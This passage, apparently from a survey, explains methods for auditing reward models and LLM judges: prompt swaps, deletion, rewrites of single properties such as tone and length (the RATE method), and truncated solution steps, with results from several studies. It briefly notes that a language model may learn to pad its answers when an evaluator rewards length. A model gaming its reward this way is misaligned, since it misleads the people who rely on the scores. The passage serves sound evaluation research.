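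The same argument arises over permutation importance, a popular method that shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse a model's predictions become. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) notes that the shuffled data may include retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. It proposes limiting the shuffling to keep new points closer to the original ones. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) finds that shuffling causes significant errors, which vary with the type of model, because flexible models have to extrapolate to such points. Its main alternatives are to retrain the model after shuffling or to draw replacement values conditional on the other columns.

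For evaluators, "true to the model" is the better aim, because a developer needs to know what happens when questions and solutions stop matching. But some mismatches are more realistic than others. A language model might solve the cookie problem by dividing by 15 people instead of 16, but it's close to impossible for a cookie solution to appear under a milk problem unless someone is trying to fool the evaluator. An auditor can therefore look for questions that make the solution wrong in the way real solutions are wrong.

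### Preferences that survive any prompt

Random swaps do answer one question well, which is how much of a score depends on the response alone. The average score of a response over many random questions is

$$\bar r(y)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[r_\theta(x',y)\big],$$

and the average swap effect is $r_\theta(x,y)-\bar r(y)$. Mao and colleagues make a similar division. They call the part determined by the response alone the prompt-free reward, and the part that comes from prompt and response together the prompt-related reward, though they define both through information theory instead of a plain average.

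A preference between two responses can be prompt-free too. Suppose one response beats another by 2 points under the right prompt and by an average of 2 points under random prompts. The right prompt then contributed nothing to the preference. Mao and colleagues found roughly this for one public reward model.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report figures that look quite different. They compared responses to the same prompt and estimated how much a reward model's score rises when the human rating rises by one standard deviation. For five of their six main models, the rise on HelpSteer2 was 0.27 to 0.53 standard deviations with the right prompts but only 0.06 to 0.14 with random wrong ones, so most of these models' preference for better responses depended on the prompt. For the sixth, Tulu 3, the rise fell only from 0.30 to 0.23. On the older HelpSteer data, three of the models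 gave slightly higher scores to the worse responses when the prompt was wrong.

The studies measured different things. Mao and colleagues looked at the size of the gaps, not their agreement with human ratings, and used pairs from their model's own training data, where the model may have memorised which response wins. Still, the contrast between Tulu 3 and the other five suggests that prompt-free preferences are a problem in some reward models but not all.

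### How far away should the new prompt be?

*Poolwise* also tested replacements at several distances from the original prompt. Besides random prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the most similar prompts in the dataset. For each original, they also had a language model write three prompts on a related task and three paraphrases. On smaller sets of 170 to 199 prompts, they tried a sub-question of the original prompt and a larger question that contains it. The table gives the average fall in score, in standard deviations of the original scores, except in the paraphrase column, which gives the average size of the change in either direction.

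| Reward model | Random | Most similar in dataset | Related task | Sub-question | Larger question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 3.04 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 | 3.31 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 0.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 3.16 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 3.12 | 2.16 | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
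| DPA Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 2.93 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

The most similar prompts had nearly the same effect as random ones, probably because the most similar of about 500 varied prompts is usually still about something else. An auditor who wants a close match will generally have to write one.

When the prompt was replaced with a related task, the penalty for every model except Tulu 3 was between half and three-quarters of the penalty for a random prompt. So the models do respond to a change of task when the topic stays the same, but part of the penalty for a random prompt seems to come from the change of topic.

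The drops for sub-questions and larger questions are even smaller, as they should be, because a response to the full question usually answers the sub-question, along with unrequested material, and answers part of the larger question. These drops are still four to eight times the average effect of a paraphrase, so the models are reacting to more than a change in wording. Another language model judged that 90% of the paraphrases preserved the task, and excluding the rest hardly changed the results.

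Testing each response with a single wrong prompt is not enough, because the choice of wrong prompt changed the score about as much as the choice of response did. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore averaged over several wrong prompts.

Part of that variation may be unrelated to the response. Training on pairs leaves a constant $c(x)$ undetermined for each prompt, and exchanging $x$ for $x'$ adds $c(x)-c(x')$ to the swap effect. With random swaps, every prompt in the dataset is about as likely to be an original as a replacement, so these constants cancel on average. They may not cancel when a language model writes the replacements, because a reward model may score prompts in the language model's style higher or lower overall.

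*Poolwise* controls for this by replacing every response with one fixed reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." This reply suits all prompts equally badly, so the original prompt should have no advantage. Against four random prompts, the original ranked first 19% to 21% of the time, where chance is 20%. Against the three related tasks, where chance is 25%, five models were also at chance, but the original ranked first 43% of the time for the DPA model and 47% for the Llama-based Skywork model. Some of these two models' related-task penalty must therefore come from the prompts themselves. The prompts can't explain all of it, because with the real responses the original ranked first at least 94% of the time.

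### A missing marker

The effect of a swap also depends on formatting details. Five of the six reward models normally receive a marker that shows where the input ends. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left this marker out, the random-prompt penalty fell from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM, from 3.64 to 0.68 for ArmoRM and from 3.16 to 0.51 for the Qwen-based Skywork model. Leaving out a similar marker at the start changed the penalties by at most 0.12.

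Reward models commonly give their score at the last token, so the models had probably learned to score at the marker and did worse at an unfamiliar place. An auditor who forgot the marker would conclude that URM hardly uses the prompt. This is the confound of off-distribution inputs again, and it hides reliance here even though the test deletes nothing from the question or the response. Before interpreting a small swap effect, an auditor should check that the evaluator reproduces its published accuracy with the same input format.

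The unit of measurement matters too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models from one base model on the same data, using either ratings or Bradley-Terry comparisons. Both kinds ranked responses about equally well, but a random prompt lowered scores by an average of 2.75 standard deviations after training on ratings and 2.00 after training on comparisons. The results did not overlap across five runs of each.

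The comparison-trained models appear to rely less on the prompt than the rating-trained models, but about half of that difference comes from the choice of unit. The undetermined constants spread the comparison-trained models' scores out, which makes any penalty look smaller when it is measured in standard deviations. About 54% of the variation in the Bradley-Terry scores lay between prompts, compared with 33% for the rating-trained models. Dividing by the spread among responses to the same prompt instead gives penalties of roughly 3.4 for the rating-trained models and 2.9 for the comparison-trained ones.

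### Similar questions with different answers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built a test called Contrast Instructions. They searched four datasets for pairs of instructions that a language model rated as similar but not equivalent, where each instruction had its own preferred response. One pair consists of a request for the three primary colours in the subtractive colour model (cyan, magenta and yellow) and a request for those in the additive model (red, green and blue).

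Call the instructions $x_A$ and $x_B$ and their responses $y_A$ and $y_B$. Instruction consistency is the share of cases where

$$r_\theta(x_A,y_A)>r_\theta(x_B,y_A),$$

so it counts how often the swap effect is positive. Response consistency keeps the instruction and exchanges the response, and counts how often $r_\theta(x_A,y_A)>r_\theta(x_A,y_B)$.

Reward models built on LLaMA 7B scored 49.4% on instruction consistency and 53.6% on response consistency, where guessing would score 50%. A majority vote among three of the researchers scored about 82% on both, using 100 examples. Changes to training and scoring raised the models' results only to 54.1% and 57.3%.

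The undetermined constants could explain the result for instruction consistency. If $c(x_A)$ and $c(x_B)$ differ by more than the effect of a mismatch, the sign of the comparison is close to random even for a model that uses the instruction. The constants can't explain the result for response consistency, because both scores share an instruction and the constant cancels, so these models really were poor at telling which of two similar instructions a response belonged to.

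More recent reward models seem much better at this. The models in *Poolwise* ranked the original prompt above three related tasks at least 94% of the time, although those tasks may have been easier to tell apart than the pairs in Contrast Instructions. In another recent test, however, an ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model trained by Lu and colleagues preferred on-topic responses to versions that drifted off topic only 50.0% of the time. That test changed the responses and kept the prompts the same.

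Contrast Instructions supplies two questions and two responses, and an auditor can make fuller use of them by combining all four scores:

$$S=\big[r_\theta(x_A,y_A)-r_\theta(x_B,y_A)\big]-\big[r_\theta(x_A,y_B)-r_\theta(x_B,y_B)\big].$$

Anything that depends only on the question, or only on the response (such as its length or tone), appears in $S$ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the effect of how well the question and response fit together.

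For the cookie problem, let $x_A$ be the original question and $x_B$ the version with 8 people, and let their solutions $y_A$ and $y_B$ end in the correct answers, 6 and 12. An evaluator that scores matching pairs 0.95 and mismatched pairs 0.05 gets $S = 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80$. One that checks only the arithmetic gets 0, as does one that gives long questions lower scores. The fixed-reply control in *Poolwise* uses the same idea but replaces $y_B$ with a reply that fits neither prompt.

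### Deletion and swaps on the same judges

*What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) applies both deletion and swaps to one set of judges. Each judge receives a piece of generated music and the text prompt used to generate it, then rates either the musical quality or how well the music matches the prompt. The study covered five open models and 2,748 clips from 31 music generators. Experts had rated every clip on both quality and prompt match.

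With the audio, the judges' quality ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.11 to 0.31. Without it, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.05. A judge could get a correlation above zero without hearing anything, because some prompts lead to better music than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the correlation a judge could reach from the prompt alone, using the experts' ratings of other generators' clips for the same prompt. This floor was 0.08 for quality and 0.19 for matching the prompt. Without audio, no judge did better than the floor, and for matching the prompt they all did worse.

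The researchers kept the prompt but replaced the clip with one of similar length from another generator. They tested whether the judge's score followed the experts' rating of the new clip or of the original. Because both clips share a prompt, the original clip's rating may still predict the score slightly, so the relevant measure is the difference in how well the two ratings predict it.

When the judges rated the match with the prompt, all five followed the new clip. When they rated quality, only two did so reliably.

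Deletion and swapping give the most conflicting results for Qwen2.5-Omni. Among clips from the same generator, removing the audio reduced the correlation between the model's quality ratings and the experts' by 0.05, a small but statistically clear loss, which suggests that the model uses the audio when it rates quality. But after a swap, its quality ratings did not follow the quality of the new clip.

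A further analysis suggests why. The judge's quality ratings rose with the experts' ratings of how well the clip matched the prompt, and fell slightly with their ratings of quality. The judge apparently used the audio, but to rate how well it matched the prompt rather than how good it was. The swap tested whether the audio affected the ratings in the right way, whereas deletion could show only that it affected them.

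Unlike most question swaps, these swaps always produce realistic pairs, because each new clip is a real attempt at the same prompt. Unlike the conditional draw in the example with two features, this one still reveals reliance, because 25 of the generators worked from the same 100 prompts with varying success. An auditor of a mathematical evaluator can get the same benefit by sampling several solutions to each question and swapping them. Swapping questions this way would require many real questions that share one solution, and these hardly exist.

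A large effect can also be a bad sign. When the researchers paired clips with the wrong prompts, the quality ratings from Qwen3-Omni, the strongest judge, fell by 1.05 points on a five-point scale, while those from the other four judges fell by at most 0.11. The judges were told to rate musical quality, which doesn't depend on the prompt paired with the clip. Before an audit, someone has to decide whether the evaluator should use the part being swapped.

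Wording mattered far more here than in *Poolwise*. With three wordings of an instruction asking for the same quality rating, one judge, Music Flamingo, had correlations of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.00 with the experts. This study reworded the grading instruction, while *Poolwise* reworded the user's prompt, so an auditor of a prompted judge should vary both.

### Choosing questions to swap in

The value of a swap depends on which shortcuts it can expose. Suppose an evaluator accepts the cookie solution when it is paired with its original question. The evaluator might be checking only that the two share a topic, only that they share numbers, or that the solution answers the question. The table shows how each type of evaluator would respond to four replacement questions.

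| Question given with the cookie solution | Checks topic | Checks numbers | Checks the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, reworded | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The milk problem | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The same question with 8 people | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Beth gives away 16 of the cookies. How many are left? | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

The milk problem, which is the typical random swap, doesn't distinguish the three evaluators. It is still a useful and easy first test, because an evaluator that accepts the cookie solution even there is ignoring the question almost completely. The change to 8 people identifies the evaluator that checks only the topic. The last question keeps the cookies and all the original numbers, but its answer is 80, so only an evaluator that follows the task will reject the solution.

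Near questions take more work than random ones. A language model can draft them, but someone must solve each new problem to check that the answer has changed. For example, the answer is still 6 if the new question is "Beth gives 16 cookies to each person. How many people get cookies?"

The paraphrases provide a baseline for the other results. If rewording the question moves the score by 0.2 on average, a drop of 0.2 for the version with 8 people is no evidence that the evaluator responded to the changed number. Paraphrases can also expose an evaluator that only looks for matching digits. Such an evaluator may reject the cookie solution when the question says "sixteen", and its rejection of the version with 8 people should then count for less.

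## Rewriting one property of a response

An auditor can delete or replace a question but can't remove a response's length or tone, because every response has both. To test whether an evaluator relies on either property, the auditor needs versions of a response that differ only in that property.

Comparing existing responses is easier than rewriting them, but if long answers also tend to be better researched, their higher scores may have nothing to do with length. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared two Gemma judges that often scored the same text differently. The gap between their scores correlated most strongly with length and style. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual gaps and had a language model either shorten them to about 70% of their length, keeping the technical claims and numbers, or remove their hedges and rhetorical emphasis. The gaps changed by 0.02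 and 0.04 standard deviations, respectively, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. With so few texts, the test could have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but length and hedging probably explain little of the gap.

In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) study a simple model where judges' scores mix quality with a surface property. They prove that even unlimited ordinary scores aren't enough to tell which of the two is quality, but that edits changing only the surface property make it possible.

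### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity such an audit should estimate. Let $y(1)$ be a response with some property, such as a friendly tone, and $y(0)$ the same response without it. The average treatment effect is

$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y(1))-r_\theta(x,y(0))\big].$$

The average can also cover only the responses that already have the property, or only those that lack it. These two averages may differ. For example, making a curt answer friendly could raise its score by more than making a friendly answer curt would lower it.

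Only one of the two versions exists, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the other and told it to change nothing else. It still changed other things, and nearly always corrected typos. One film review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When asked to make the review start with a consonant, GPT-4o began it with "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and corrected the rest of the spelling too. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6.

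RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, uses that third version. It compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite and leaves the original out. If $\text{Re}(y,w)$ is the rewrite of $y$ with the property set to $w$, the estimate for a response that lacks the property is

$$r_\theta\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big)-r_\theta\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big).$$

For a response that has the property, the difference in reward is $r_\theta(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1))-r_\theta(x,\text{Re}(y,0))$. RATE averages these differences over the dataset. The rewriter produced both texts in each comparison, so both should have its side effects.

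Suppose an auditor wants to know how much a reward model favours a friendly tone. The scores below are invented.

| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Naive comparison of original and first rewrite | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 1.0 | Friendly, 1.5 | Neutral, 1.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Friendly, 1.2 | Neutral, 1.3 | Friendly, 1.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

In the naive comparison, friendliness appears to add 0.5 to the score of the neutral original. But when the friendly version is rewritten to be neutral again, it scores 1.3, which is 0.3 more than the original. The rewriter therefore added 0.3, perhaps by tidying the prose, and the tone added 0.2. When the original is friendly, the neutral version gets the extra 0.3, so friendliness wrongly appears to lower the score in the naive comparison.

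If half the responses were originally neutral and half friendly, these errors would cancel, since the average of +0.5 and −0.1 is +0.2. A single rewrite is therefore most misleading when one kind of response is more common than the other or gives the rewriter more to fix.

One example in *RATE* looks much like the first row. The reward model ArmoRM gave an untidy answer about solid-state drives a score of 0.134. A longer rewrite scored 0.174, and when GPT-4o shortened that rewrite, the result scored 0.163. About three-quarters of the gain remained after the second rewrite, though the text may not have returned quite to its original length.

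### What the correction assumes

The correction needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it makes a text friendlier as when it makes it more neutral. The side effects must also add to the score separately, without changing how much the property itself is worth. If $a(w)$ is the part of the score that depends on the property and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and $b$ is the average contribution of the side effects, then

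$$\big[a(1)+b\big]-\big[a(0)+b\big]=a(1)-a(0).$$

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is then correct on average, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses.

The assumption about direction is doubtful for length, because models tend to add facts when they lengthen a text and remove them when they shorten it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which used RATE to study five properties, gives a sample edit for length. The short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and that stress hormones fall. If a second rewrite removes those facts along with the extra words, their effect on the score doesn't cancel out, and RATE counts it as an effect of length.

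The method can also miss a real effect when the first rewrite destroys information. In one test of helpfulness, GPT-4o turned a summary of treatments for anxiety into "There are pills and talking", and the score from ArmoRM fell from 0.164 to 0.047. When told to make this helpful again, GPT-4o could only ask for more details, and that reply scored 0.040. RATE therefore estimates the effect of helpfulness for this response as −0.007, although removing the helpful content had lowered the score by 0.117. RATE is safer for properties that a rewriter can restore, such as tone or formatting.

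An auditor can test the assumption about direction by having the rewriter rework a neutral response while keeping it neutral. If the assumption holds in the invented example, the result should average about 1.3, like the text that became friendly and then neutral again. If it averages 1.1, the score depends on which rewrites the text went through, and the corrected figure of +0.2 is unreliable.

### Tests with a known answer

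To test RATE, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews, but only to those that started with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should have almost no effect on the reward. As they added more typos, the comparison of existing reviews and the comparison with a single rewrite both increasingly suggested that starting with a vowel lowered the reward, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

They then used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, since length should hardly affect its output. They selected about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, ranging from half the positive reviews being long to all the positive reviews being long and all the negative ones short. The estimate from comparing existing reviews closely tracked the resulting correlation between length and sentiment. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became more negative as the correlation grew, while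 RATE's estimate didn't change.

The true effect in both tests is about zero, so they show that RATE avoids reporting a false effect, but not that it measures the size of a real one correctly. In a third test, on helpfulness, the effect should be positive, and RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant as the researchers changed the mix of responses, but nobody knows the correct value. The typo test also suits the method, because a rewriter that always fixes typos automatically satisfies the assumption about direction.

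On real reward models, comparing existing responses gave much larger estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller estimates for sentiment. The developers of one model had tried to remove several biases of an earlier model, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimate, they achieved less than it first appeared, partly because the earlier model's preference for length was smaller than people thought. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for RATE cost about $60.

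### When the verdict should change and when it shouldn't

A tone effect of +0.2 isn't necessarily a fault, since users may prefer friendly answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore asked people to choose between the same pairs of rewrites that they gave to four reward models and three judges. They collected three votes on each pair, with 100 pairs for each property. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred the list too, and the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and for jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all the properties, models and people disagreed 39.4% of the time.

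An auditor who knows the correct verdict can make edits that preserve it, such as turning prose into bullet points when the task is to check facts, or edits that change it, such as inserting a false claim. Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the task. A change of tone, for example, should affect a judge of politeness but not a judge of accuracy. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for judges, includes both kinds of edit.

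If the verdict changes after a harmless edit, the evaluator may rely on something irrelevant. It may also be inconsistent, which the auditor can check by having it score the unedited text again. If the verdict stays the same after an edit that should change it, the evaluator has probably missed the change, though a coarse rating scale can hide a small reaction. Neither test is enough alone, because an evaluator that always says "correct" passes the first and one that reverses its verdict after every edit passes the second.

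Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, using seven judges that decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Three people read every edited pair without knowing which version was the original, and the researchers kept only the edits that had the intended effect on most of them. The researchers then asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cut-off at which it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed.

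| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | No | 2.9% |
| More or less formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Clauses in a different order | No | 8.4% |
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions under which an effect held | Yes | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

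Overall, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the important ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive to important edits and changed its verdict on 56.1% of them, while Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict on 9.3%. An audit that used only harmless edits would have rated Llama 4 Scout among the best judges, since it kept its verdict on 97.9% of those.

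*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found similar insensitivity even when the responses differed much more. A language model wrote one response that met a grading criterion and one that violated it, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge graded each separately. Across 493 valid pairs, the two verdicts differed in the right direction 37.7% of the time, were the same 39.6% of the time, and differed in the wrong direction 22.7% of the time. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%, 50% and 25%, so this judge did only modestly better than chance.

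### A statistical test for reward models

Reward models give continuous scores, so an audit can detect shifts too small to reverse a preference. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turned this into a statistical test:

1. Take pairs with a known better response and calculate the model's confidence in it, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that it wins.
2. Alter the prompts or the responses and calculate the confidence again.
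3. Subtract the new confidence from the old for each pair, then divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. This is the effect size.
4. Randomly reverse the signs of the drops many times and count how often the test statistic is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in 9 of 999 trials, the p-value is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01.
5. Adjust for the number of tests, since each audit tries ten kinds of alteration and some would look significant by chance.

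Step 4 works because, if the alteration had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as an equal rise.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models. On everyday chat, swapping words for synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models and translating the responses reduced that of 22, while expanding the responses affected only four. The researchers suggest that the models rely on superficial word matching. That may be right, but they describe the synonym and translation edits inconsistently, as both preserving the core meaning and altering it. If the synonyms blurred a distinction between the better and the worse response, lower confidence was appropriate. A model may also be worse at judging text in another language, which gives an auditor little evidence about what it relies on in English.

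The test detects only drops in confidence, which makes sense when the concern is a model becoming less reliable. An audit of what a model relies on should also look for rises. When responses were made longer and given structured Markdown formatting, one Skywork model's confidence rose, with an effect size of 0.49. The test doesn't flag this shift, although it was larger than most of the significant drops.

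Zang and colleagues also checked whether the results matter in training. They took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two language models, one on clean data and one on altered data. The higher the reward model's risk score, the worse the language model trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, the test used only ten reward models, and choosing them from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to get.

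### Separating length from content

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used both kinds of edit to study length. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each response in more or fewer words with the same content, which shouldn't change the verdict. It also wrote versions of the same length with worse content, which should change the verdict.

They sampled 50,000 pairs from a large preference dataset, choosing only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer. They then matched the lengths of the two responses while trying to keep the content. They counted a pair as length-biased if matching the lengths reversed a reward model's preference in more than half of the comparisons for that pair. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47%) met this criterion.

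The rate among all pairs is probably lower, because the sample includes only pairs that the longer response had won. The rate is also not corrected for the rewriter's side effects, which could reverse a close preference even if length had no effect. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the responses at their original length would show how often this happens.

Kim and colleagues then retrained a reward model with these pairs. On comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter response, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Chance is 50%, and the new model's average on RewardBench was also close to that, at 50.6%. It seems to have lost its preference for length without becoming much better at recognising good content. It was still more useful for training than the old model. A language model trained with it won 37.2% of length-adjusted comparisons against Llama 2, compared with 19.0% for one trained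 with the old reward model, and its answers were about half as long.

### Did the rewrite keep the meaning?

All these results depend on whether the edits did what the researchers intended. Kim and colleagues used a trained classifier to remove rewrites that had changed the content. It rejected less than 1% of the rewrites meant to preserve content, which may be too few. When Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad claims without changing their meaning, human readers judged that 67.4% of the padded versions claimed more or less than the original. The model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim.

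Three revisions of the instructions didn't solve this. A simple program that rejected a fixed list of phrases did much better, reducing the share to 10.9%. Even then, one of the three readers usually thought a short explanatory phrase changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. Both kinds of lengthening edit were excluded from the results, so the figure for harmless edits doesn't measure the effect of length.

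Language models can help check rewrites, but they also make mistakes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) had two models vet 529 edited reviews and kept an edit only if both accepted it. This removed 84% of the failed edits and half the good ones, raising the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. When the researchers planted minor factual changes, 52% to 88% of them passed. Changing 16 people to 15 might count as minor in a restaurant review, but it would make the cookie solution wrong.

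A program can check that an edited answer still contains every number from the original, as in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. People should then read a sample. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 500 edited answers with the originals. Separate ratings for factual consistency, logical coherence and completeness helped show what kind of damage an edit had done.

### Is rewritten text ordinary text?

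Rewriting avoids blank fields, but the result can still be off-distribution. For many evaluators, the original may be the more unusual text. They were trained largely on text that language models wrote, so a human review full of typos may be further from their training data than GPT-4o's version of it. Some of the 0.3 that the rewriter added in the invented example could come from this difference. RATE should cancel this effect, since both versions it compares come from the same rewriter, but the result then describes how the evaluator treats tone in GPT-4o's prose. If friendliness affects the score more in clumsy human writing, RATE won't detect it.

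Fluent text can also combine properties in an unusual way. Kim and colleagues point out that length and content tend to go together in natural responses, so a long response that says little is outside the normal range. It is still worth testing, like the cookie solution under the milk question, because a language model may learn to pad its responses if the evaluator rewards length.

The choice of rewriter also matters. *Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in a language model's own reasoning to see how they affected its decisions. Sentences written by a person or another model had little effect, and the model often ignored or overrode them. New sentences sampled from the model itself changed its plans more often. The comparison is loose because an evaluator reads other models' text, but an unfamiliar style could similarly make a property look less important than it is. To guard against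 this, an auditor can rewrite the responses with the language model whose answers the evaluator will score, then repeat the audit with a rewriter from another developer. If one rewriter gives +0.2 for friendliness and the other gives −0.1, the estimate still depends on the rewriter.

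## Removing or changing solution steps

When an auditor deletes the question, the solution stays the same. Deleting a step changes the solution itself. Half a solution really is incomplete, and an evaluator that lowers its score may be right to do so. A change of zero is therefore no longer the natural baseline, and the auditor has to compare the change with the one a correct evaluator would make:

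$$\text{excess effect}=\big[r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y')\big]-\big[r_*(x,y)-r_*(x,y')\big].$$

Here $y'$ is the edited solution, $r_\theta$ the evaluator's score and $r_*$ the correct score.

### Three cuts to one solution

Suppose the problem about Beth's cookies continues. Each of the 16 people eats two cookies straight away, and the question is how many each has left. A correct solution has four steps:

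1. Beth bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies.
2. That makes 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
3. Split among 16 people, that is 96 / 16 = 6 each.
4. After eating 2, each person has 6 − 2 = 4 left.

The correct score after a cut depends on what the score is supposed to mean. The table gives it for three common meanings.

| Cut | Steps left | Complete, with the right answer | No error so far | Chance of ending in the right answer |
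|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9, if the model finishes correctly nine times in ten |
| Beginning | 3, 4 | 1 | Debatable, because 96 has no source | 1 |
| Middle | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | Debatable, because 6 has no source | 1 |

If an evaluator's score falls from 0.95 to 0.10 when the end of a solution is removed, the drop of 0.85 is close to correct for a score that means "complete, with the right answer". For a score that means "chance of ending in the right answer", the correct drop is 0.10, so the excess effect is 0.75.

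Two entries are debatable because graders treat unexplained numbers differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. The 96 follows from the question, but only after two multiplications that are no longer shown.

The cuts also differ in how closely the remaining solution resembles training data. Cutting the end leaves a prefix, which process reward models routinely score in training. Cutting the start or middle can leave a solution of a kind that rarely appears there, such as one that opens by dividing 96 by 16 or one whose last step uses a 6 that no earlier step produced.

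### What the truncated solutions show

Xu and colleagues concluded that the question matters less than the steps, because cutting steps generally changed scores more than deleting the question did. But some of these cuts would also change a correct evaluator's scores more than deleting the question would.

For process reward models, Xu and colleagues used the score at the last remaining step, so cutting the last half of a solution gives the score the model had already assigned at the halfway point. Suppose that score is an accurate probability $q$ of ending in the right answer, and the score for the full solution is 1 or 0. Cutting then changes the score by $1-q$ with probability $q$ and by $q$ with probability $1-q$, which averages $2q(1-q)$, or 0.32 when $q=0.8$. In the earlier example of an evaluator that caught every misread question, deleting the question changed the score by an average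 of only 0.027. So even an evaluator that uses the question perfectly can show a much larger effect from cutting steps than from deleting the question.

The best-of-N results need a similar correction. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and half of the wrong ones already contain an error by the halfway point. A perfect evaluator that receives only the first halves can reject a quarter of the candidates. Its picks from the rest are right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. With full solutions they would nearly always be right, so the evaluator keeps a third of the gain from selection. If four-fifths of the wrong candidates contained an error by the halfway point, it would keep two-thirds.

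The four real evaluators kept between 10% and 75% of their gain after this cut. The two Skywork models kept the least, though their figures are imprecise, and the two Llama models kept the most. We can't say which of these evaluators did worse than it should have without knowing where the errors fall in each set of solutions.

Cutting the beginning is more informative, because the boxed answer survives. An evaluator that could solve every problem would need only that answer, so it would lose nothing. The tested evaluators lost between 27% and 48% of their gain. Xu and colleagues interpret such losses as a sign that evaluators rely on learned reasoning patterns instead of understanding the problem. The losses suggest that these models don't work out the answer themselves. But a grader who can't solve a problem may still be able to check someone else's working, and needs to see the working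 to do that. A solution that starts halfway through also differs from the solutions the evaluator was trained on, so some of the loss may come from the unusual format.

### The score of a partial solution as a forecast

A process reward model's score is a forecast when it stands for the chance of ending in the right answer, as it does for Li and colleagues. For reward models in general, the equivalent is the expected final score over all the ways the solution might continue:

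$$r(x,y_{1:t})=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{1:t}\big].$$

This expectation depends on which model writes the remaining steps, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines it for a particular model and way of sampling. A strong model will finish Beth's problem correctly from step 2 more often than a weak one, so the correct score for the same two steps is higher with the strong model.

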